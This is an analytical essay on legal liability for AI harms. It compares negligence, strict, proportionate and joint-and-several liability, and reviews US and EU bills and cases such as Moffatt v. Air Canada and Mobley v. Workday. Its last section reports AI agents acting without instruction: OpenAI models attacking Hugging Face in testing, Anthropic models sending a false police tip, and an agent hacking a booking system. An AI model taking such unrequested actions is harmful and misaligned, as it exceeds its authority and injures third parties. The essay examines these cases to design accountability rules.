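Goldberg and Zipursky point out that Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning would remove customers' ordinary negligence claims as well as strict liability. By Goldberg and Zipursky's account, this would leave injured people with even fewer claims than they had under an English case of 1842, which allowed only a product's direct buyer to sue its maker for carelessness.

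They also object on moral grounds that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave fairness out of their analysis. The objection may be right, but it does not settle whether lawsuits make products safer.

In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell stood by their view that the costs of product liability probably outweigh its benefits for many widely sold products. Later research has weakened their case somewhat. The device studies by Rogers and by Galasso and Luo both use comparison groups and find signs that makers improve safety when they face lawsuits. But Helland and Tabarrok's results strengthen the sceptical case for products whose users can do a lot to prevent their own injuries.

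### Do markets and regulators already make AI safe enough?

The disagreement depends on what makers would do without the threat of lawsuits, as the clinic's emergency check illustrates. The check costs $5,000, brings a net gain of $10,000 a year and leaves $5,000 of expected harm. If victims sued and recovered that remaining $5,000, legal expenses would be at least another $5,000 a year.

If competition or a regulator would have led the developer to add the check anyway, those legal expenses don't improve safety. If the developer would have left it out without liability, liability is worth about $5,000 a year after legal expenses. Liability therefore pays for itself here only if there is at least an even chance that the developer would have left the check out without it.

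Polinsky and Shavell think that market pressure and regulation are strongest for widely sold products, because journalists and officials pay attention to them. AI chatbots are widely sold, and their failures attract a lot of coverage. Such coverage can prompt companies to work on safety. Galasso and Luo cite their own earlier research showing that news about CT scanner accidents led the whole industry to develop more safeguards against radiation.

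But Polinsky and Shavell also say that market pressure may fail even for a widely sold product when the harm is infrequent, hard to trace to its source, or slow to appear. The first two conditions apply to the clinic's agent, because accidents are rare and a patient may not know which model was involved in one.

Regulation of AI is much weaker than regulation of the products Polinsky and Shavell studied. When they wrote, the US car safety agency had a budget of more than $856 million, and the FDA's drug centre employed about 3,000 people. No American agency with comparable powers or resources tests general-purpose models before release. The rules in California, New York and the EU require nothing like the clinical trials that a new drug must pass. If Congress passed the Senate bill that would let the government block unsafe models, their argument would apply more strongly to AI, at least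 for the dangers that regulators checked.

Their argument is also limited to customers. They accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, because strangers do not buy its product and so cannot punish it by going elsewhere. Fishermen harmed by an oil spill are one of their examples.

Many people whom AI might harm are, like the fishermen, not the developer's customers. The victim of a cyberattack has usually bought nothing from the developer whose model the attacker used. The heart patient used the clinic's agent, but the clinic chose it and paid for it, so her bad experience affects the developer's sales only if the clinic finds out and changes supplier. The man whose follow-up visit the agent cancelled puts even less market pressure on the developer, since he never used the agent and may not know that the clinic has one. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning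 therefore supports keeping developers liable to people like him, even if it counts against some lawsuits by paying customers.

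## How should liability be divided along the AI chain?

If developers remain liable to strangers, the law must still settle how much they should pay when a deployer was careless too. Suppose the clinic's booking agent misses a heart attack and causes $1 million of harm. The clinic has only $100,000, while the developer can pay any award. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer for leaving out the $5,000 emergency check, and 80% to the clinic because nobody there read the agent's logs.

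### Four rules applied to one accident

The check cuts the yearly chance of the accident by 1.5 percentage points, so it is worth 1.5% of what the two companies together would actually pay the patient. The developer will add it only if that is at least $5,000.

| Rule | Clinic pays | Developer pays | Patient gets | Yearly value of the check | Does the developer add it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
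| Clinic alone is liable | $100,000 | Nothing | $100,000 | $1,500 | No |
| Proportionate liability | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $4,500 | No |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability on the developer alone | Nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $15,000 | Yes |

Under proportionate liability, the clinic owes $800,000 but has only $100,000. The patient bears the remaining $700,000, so neither company counts that loss when deciding whether the check is worth having. If the clinic could pay its full share, the check would be worth $15,000 under proportionate liability too. The choice between proportionate and joint and several liability therefore matters mainly when one party cannot pay its full share.

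Under joint and several liability, the developer can recover $100,000 from the clinic, so the payments end up the same as under residual developer liability.

Strict liability on the developer alone protects the patient equally well but gives the clinic no reason to be careful. Suppose the clinic could spend $150 a year to move urgent messages to the top of a nurse's screen, which would cut the remaining chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.3% and prevent $2,000 of expected harm. A clinic that could lose $100,000 in an accident would make the change because it would reduce the clinic's own expected loss by $200. A clinic that owed nothing would not make it unless the developer required it by contract and checked.

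These results assume, for simplicity, that both companies know the risks, every injured patient sues and wins, and lawsuits cost nothing. They also assume that the developer's price reflects the damages it expects to pay, so the two companies in effect weigh the cost of the check together.

The most important assumption is that the developer's share of the fault stays at 20% whether or not it adds the check. A court might instead decide that a developer with the check had taken reasonable care and owed nothing. Under proportionate liability, adding the check would then cut what the two companies expect to pay from $6,000 a year to $500. The $5,500 saving would be just enough to make the check worth adding.

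Whether the developer adds the check also depends on the percentage of fault the jury assigns to the developer. At 24% instead of 20%, the check would be worth $5,100 to the developer under proportionate liability, and the developer would add it. Few companies could predict a jury's verdict that closely.

The drawback of joint and several liability is that a developer with 1% of the fault would also have to pay $900,000. That is hard to justify if another company caused the accident by connecting the agent to an outdated calendar. A developer that expected to pay for many such accidents might stop selling to small clinics, much as DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for implants.

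Many US states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole award only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, most commonly 50% or 51%, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* explains. The compromise does not help the patient in this example, because the clinic, with 80% of the fault, would owe the full $1 million, which it does not have, while the developer would owe only its $200,000. She would again get $300,000, and the developer would again skip the check.

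### Colorado divides the fault

In 2026 Colorado adopted a form of proportionate liability for some AI systems. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. When such a decision violates state antidiscrimination law, the developer and the deployer share liability according to their relative fault. The act creates no new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. It also does not expand joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*.

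The heart patient could not rely on these rules, because a missed heart attack is not discrimination. But if the agent routinely gave wheelchair users later appointments and one of them won $50,000, a developer with 20% of the fault would owe $10,000.

The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If the clinic used its booking agent to decide which patients to drop from its list, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if the bias came from the model's training. This protects developers from liability for uses they never had in mind, but it also gives them a reason to describe the intended uses narrowly. A developer could document its agent as suitable only for scheduling while expecting clinics to use it for triage. The word "marketed" limits this tactic, since a developer that advertised the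 agent for triage could not easily disown that use.

### Europe lets the victim choose whom to sue

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers jointly and severally liable for harm from the same defect. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only a defect, and the disclosure rules described earlier make the defect easier to prove. A company that builds a booking agent counts as its manufacturer, and the developer of a defective model inside it can be liable as the maker of a component.

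A clinic that uses the agent is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the agent. A patient could still sue the clinic for negligence under national law. The clinic's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturers owed her, though her own might. The manufacturers cannot exclude their liability to her by contract, but they can usually seek contributions from one another.

In the example, a European patient who proved the model was defective could collect her whole loss from the developer, even if the clinic had little money. The developer would therefore have good reason to add the check. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help someone who lost only money or a place in a fitness class.

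### The AI LEAD Act's ambiguous sentence

Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* would make developers liable under federal law for careless designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about their products. They would also be strictly liable for defects that made a product unreasonably dangerous, even if they had taken all possible care. A plaintiff challenging a design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The bill covers financial loss, damage to reputation and serious emotional distress as well as physical injury.

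The bill would hold deployers liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A clinic that forgot to read its logs would not be liable as a developer, but it might still owe damages for negligence under state law, which the bill would displace only where the two conflict.

If both companies contributed to the harm, the bill would hold each jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally means liability for more than one's own portion. Taken literally, the phrase would make a developer with a 20% share of a $1 million harm owe $200,000. Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, omits the phrase and suggests that the developer could owe the full $1 million.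 In the example, the developer adds the check if it could owe the full amount, but not if it would owe only $200,000.

Under the bill, if a developer is insolvent or outside the reach of American courts, a deployer could be liable to the same extent as the developer, and could then try to recover the money from it. If the developer is in court and can pay, a judge would have to dismiss the claims against a deployer that had neither modified nor misused the system.

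This is roughly the reverse of residual developer liability, because the deployer covers the developer's shortfall. It would give a hospital a reason to avoid a model from a company that nobody could find or sue. It would do less for a patient whose clinic had only $100,000, since the clinic could not cover the developer's share. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which should make some of them easier to sue.

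### Making developers pay even when they were careful

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October 2026, goes furthest toward strict liability for developers. It would hold them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. It would also help third parties sue developers more easily (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The emphasis on third parties makes sense because they cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer product or negotiating a contract.

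A statute could make the developer strictly liable and also preserve negligence claims against the clinic as deployer, which would still have up to $100,000 at stake. That combination avoids the main weakness of the last rule in the table, though courts would still have to decide how to divide the damages between the two companies.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published two model bills that use different rules for different sizes of harm. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) would apply product liability to frontier models. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable to the victim, and would divide the cost among themselves according to what each contributed.

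The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would instead make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes and exempt deployers and end users from the new liability. The bill would define a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whether from a single event or over any 12 months.

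The exemption would reduce compensation only a little, because few deployers could pay for harm on that scale. It might have a larger effect on deterrence. A power company that let an agent run part of the grid without supervision should have a reason to worry about a blackout. The bill addresses this by preserving existing claims, including negligence claims against the power company.

Developers that publish their models for download would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by modified versions. This would partly close the gap that residual liability leaves for open models. However, it might also lead developers to stop publishing useful and reasonably safe models, since they could not charge users for the added risk.

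### Contracts that send the bill back

A court's division of liability may not last if the companies have agreed on a different one. In both model bills, the Future of Life Institute complains that developers use business contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model.

The effect of such a clause depends on the customer's assets. If the clinic with $100,000 promises to reimburse the developer for everything, the developer still ends up paying $900,000, because the clinic has nothing more to give. A hospital with $10 million could reimburse the whole award, so the developer would expect to pay nothing.

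The hospital would then have a reason to buy the $5,000 check. The clause would not reduce safety if the hospital knew how well the check worked, but a hospital that underestimated the check might turn it down. Indemnity clauses are therefore most damaging when customers have money but know little about the product.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* treats the split of liability between a developer and a deployer as mainly a matter for contract law, since both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. Its example is Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model. Microsoft can protect its interests in a negotiation, but a clinic that accepts a developer's standard terms has much less bargaining power.

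Lawmakers have proposed several limits on these clauses, and the Future of Life Institute would void any contract that shifts a frontier developer's liability onto others. That would protect the clinic, but it would also stop a large hospital from accepting the risk in return for a lower price, even one that had tested the model thoroughly and supervised it well.

The AI LEAD Act would bar contract terms that "unreasonably" limit liability, and Senator Blackburn's draft has a similar provision, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. Neither the word "unreasonably" nor Mondaq's summary makes clear whether the ban would cover indemnities. A developer could argue that an indemnity does not limit its liability, because an injured patient can still collect from the developer.

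Colorado's narrower rule voids clauses that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory acts (Holland & Knight, 2026). A similar rule for physical injuries seems the best of these options. The hospital could still agree to cover its own staff's mistakes, but the developer could not make it pay for a fault in the model's training.

### Four proposals from legal scholars

Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability because it rewards developers for finding safeguards that no court or regulator has yet thought of. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because it takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. A developer earns only part of the value its model creates, so making the developer pay for all the harm could stop it from releasing a model that does much more good than harm.

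Suppose a model is worth $100 million to society, of which the developer keeps $20 million, and causes $30 million of harm despite all known precautions. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it. Under negligence it would release the model, and society would gain $70 million.

Suppose the developer could spend $5 million to discover a new safeguard that would cut the harm to $10 million. Under strict liability it would do so, release the model and earn $5 million, and society would gain $85 million. Under negligence it would have no financial reason to look for the safeguard, unless reasonable care already required such research. Which side is right therefore depends largely on how many good safeguards remain undiscovered. For frontier AI there are probably many, which favours Weil's position, though some models would still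 benefit society on balance while causing more harm than their developers could afford to pay for.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would narrow the difference by letting some plaintiffs reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. It would apply when a model's behavior is closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. The rule might well cover an agent that tells a patient with crushing chest pain to wait a week. The patient would not have to find the flaw in the model's training, but the developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful. A comparable rule in the AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

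Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would go beyond strict product liability for one class of harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, whether or not anyone was at fault or the product was defective. The proposal has three conditions:

- The AI business can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else whom liability could influence.
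- Liability cannot usefully influence consumers. They misjudge risks, and their health insurers do not charge them more for using risky AI products.
- The risk that remains is insurable, because accidents happen independently of one another.

The heart patient's case seems to meet the second condition. Her insurer does not know that she sends her symptoms to a booking agent, so she saves no money by choosing a clinic with a safer agent. The third condition is less certain to hold, because clinics that use the same model may all have accidents at once.

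Logue's model is workers' compensation. An agency would award fixed benefits under a federal statute, and injured people would lose their right to sue under state law. Victims would probably be paid much sooner than through a lawsuit. But the effect on safety would depend on the size of the benefits. If the schedule allowed $300,000 for the patient's $1 million loss, the emergency check would be worth only $4,500, as under proportionate liability. The benefit would have to be about $333,000 before the check was worth its cost.

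Deciding which injuries arise from the use of AI could also be difficult. The agent delayed treatment of the patient's blocked artery but did not cause the blockage. Somebody would have to estimate how much of the damage an earlier appointment would have prevented, so the scheme would remove disputes about fault but not about causation.

Logue would not apply the scheme to financial or legal AI. When markets fall, almost all investors lose at once, and an AI adviser's operator that had to cover those losses would be insuring something it could not control. Logue would keep liability for negligent advice, disloyalty and failures to carry out instructions. Liability for failures to carry out instructions would be strict, so an operator whose system bought the wrong shares would be liable without proof of carelessness.

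In *Untangling AI Liability*, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that treating every AI system as a product, or every system as a service, will usually be unworkable. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the setting and the type of harm. They accept that this goes against the history of tort law, which has moved over centuries toward a more uniform standard of care.

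They also think that people exaggerate how hard it is to judge systems whose inner workings nobody can see. A court can ask whether the company acted reasonably, or whether a better design was available, without reconstructing how the AI reached its answer. In the clinic's case, a jury would need to know that the agent missed clear symptoms and that a $5,000 check would probably have caught them.

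Varied rules would make planning harder for developers of general-purpose models, who would have to account for all of them when training a single system. The same model may book an appointment, interpret a symptom and recommend an investment within an hour, and a different rule might apply to each. But by the time of a lawsuit, the court will know what kind of harm occurred, so rules based on the harm should be easier to apply than rules based on the type of AI system.

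### Where jurors put the blame

Rules that divide liability by fault depend on jurors, who may not divide it as the law expects. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November 2026, tested this in an online experiment with 199 American participants. Each read two of four stories about accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan or data loss.

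Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide fault again.

Jurors often moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the deployer, as they would have if they saw the AI as merely the deployer's tool. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is too wide to show how large the problem is, but even the lower figure would matter to victims.

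Suppose a juror first assigns 30% of the fault to the AI, 60% to the clinic and 10% to the heart patient, because she could have called an ambulance. She can claim $900,000 of her $1 million loss if the AI's share goes to the clinic, but only $600,000 if it goes to her. In states that bar claims by people with half or more of the blame, a shift of this size could leave some victims with nothing.

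In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how certain liability rules worked, such as joint and several liability or rules that give a partly responsible victim nothing. An on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay. Few participants changed their answers enough to move a party across a legal threshold, and those who did gave reasons other than the rule or the money.

The researchers conclude that states could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would adjust their findings to defeat the rule. If jurors shifted blame to a user who cannot pay, the victim could collect the user's share from the deployer, but any blame they shifted to the victim would still reduce the award.

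The participants decided alone, without lawyers or deliberation, and did not know whether anyone could afford to pay. The stories also had no separate developer, so the experiment provides little evidence of how jurors would split the blame between a clinic and the company behind its model. A judge could reduce the problem by telling jurors at the start that the AI is not a party and that they should consider who designed it and who put it to use.

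### Air Canada and Workday

Air Canada appealed to the same intuition that a machine can be to blame. In 2022 its website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own words, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

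A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound. If a company could blame its software, it could escape liability by replacing an employee with a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's bills would write the rule against blaming software into law, barring developers from arguing in their defense that a model acted on its own.

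The tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier should share the cost. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns a supplier's liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's hiring software turned him down. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue the employers.

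In July 2024 the court let the main claims proceed. It reasoned that if employers had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, the company could be liable as their legal agent, meaning someone who acts on their behalf. Otherwise, the court reasoned, employers could hand decisions to a software company that applicants had no way to sue. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and nobody has yet proved that it does.

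The Workday case shows why a victim may need to sue the developer directly. Each employer sees only its own decisions, and one rejection looks ordinary. Workday is much better placed to notice if its software rejects older applicants at hundreds of companies. But the court's reasoning fits software that performs a task employers have handed over. It would apply less easily to a general-purpose model that an employer had itself set up to screen candidates.

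### When nobody gave the order

Most rules for dividing liability assume that a person chose to do something with the AI, but agents can now cause harm that no one asked for. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing.

In that case the choice between developer and user liability made no difference, because OpenAI both built and ran the models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the court accepts that theory, liability will depend on whether OpenAI should have expected that the models might attack and what it did to prevent it, not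 on whether anyone told them to.

Liability is harder to divide when the agent is working for a customer. Suppose that once in every million tasks, an agent does something harmful that nobody requested, at an average cost to others of $10,000. A person who gives it 1,000 tasks a year has a 0.1% chance of such an incident, or $10 of expected harm. Even if he were liable, he would have little reason to investigate which agent was safest. A developer with a million customers like him would see about 1,000 incidents and $10 million of harm each year. It could learn from them, and if it had to pay for the harm, it would gain from any safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented.

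Customers control some of the risk, because they decide whether an agent can spend money and whether it gets their passwords or only their calendars. So there is a case for holding them liable if they give an agent dangerous permissions without good reason, while leaving the developer liable for what the agent does with ordinary permissions.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy divides responsibility along similar lines for hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would impose civil and criminal liability on developers and operators. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the plan as making companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc instead describes developers as liable if they fail to put reasonable limits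 on their models' hacking skills.

Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a developer that never tested whether its agent would hack a booking site could say that it did not know. Under the stricter standard of reasonable limits, the failure to test might itself make the developer liable, which gives developers a much better reason to look for dangerous behavior.

Neither version would necessarily help the person who lost a place in an Australian fitness class when another customer's agent allegedly hacked the booking system. That customer had only asked the agent for a place, which was not reckless. If the developer had also set sensible limits and the agent got around them, nobody would be liable. The CLAIM Act's rule would cover that case if it counts a lost place as harm. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt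 strict liability for AI developers.

Some acts that nobody told an AI to take cause no injury that negligence law usually recognises. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Someone accused in such a tip might suffer fear and damage to their reputation, but no physical injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan's expanded duty of care might cover that person, because sending the police a false accusation resembles serious human wrongdoing. The AI LEAD Act would cover reputational injury directly.

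Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the Hugging Face attack with a bill that would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately. A shutdown system could limit the damage from an agent nobody is directing, but only after somebody notices the problem. On September 29, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House that makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding". A morally binding commitment gives an injured person no right to sue, though a lawyer might use it to argue that the company had accepted a standard and failed to meet it.
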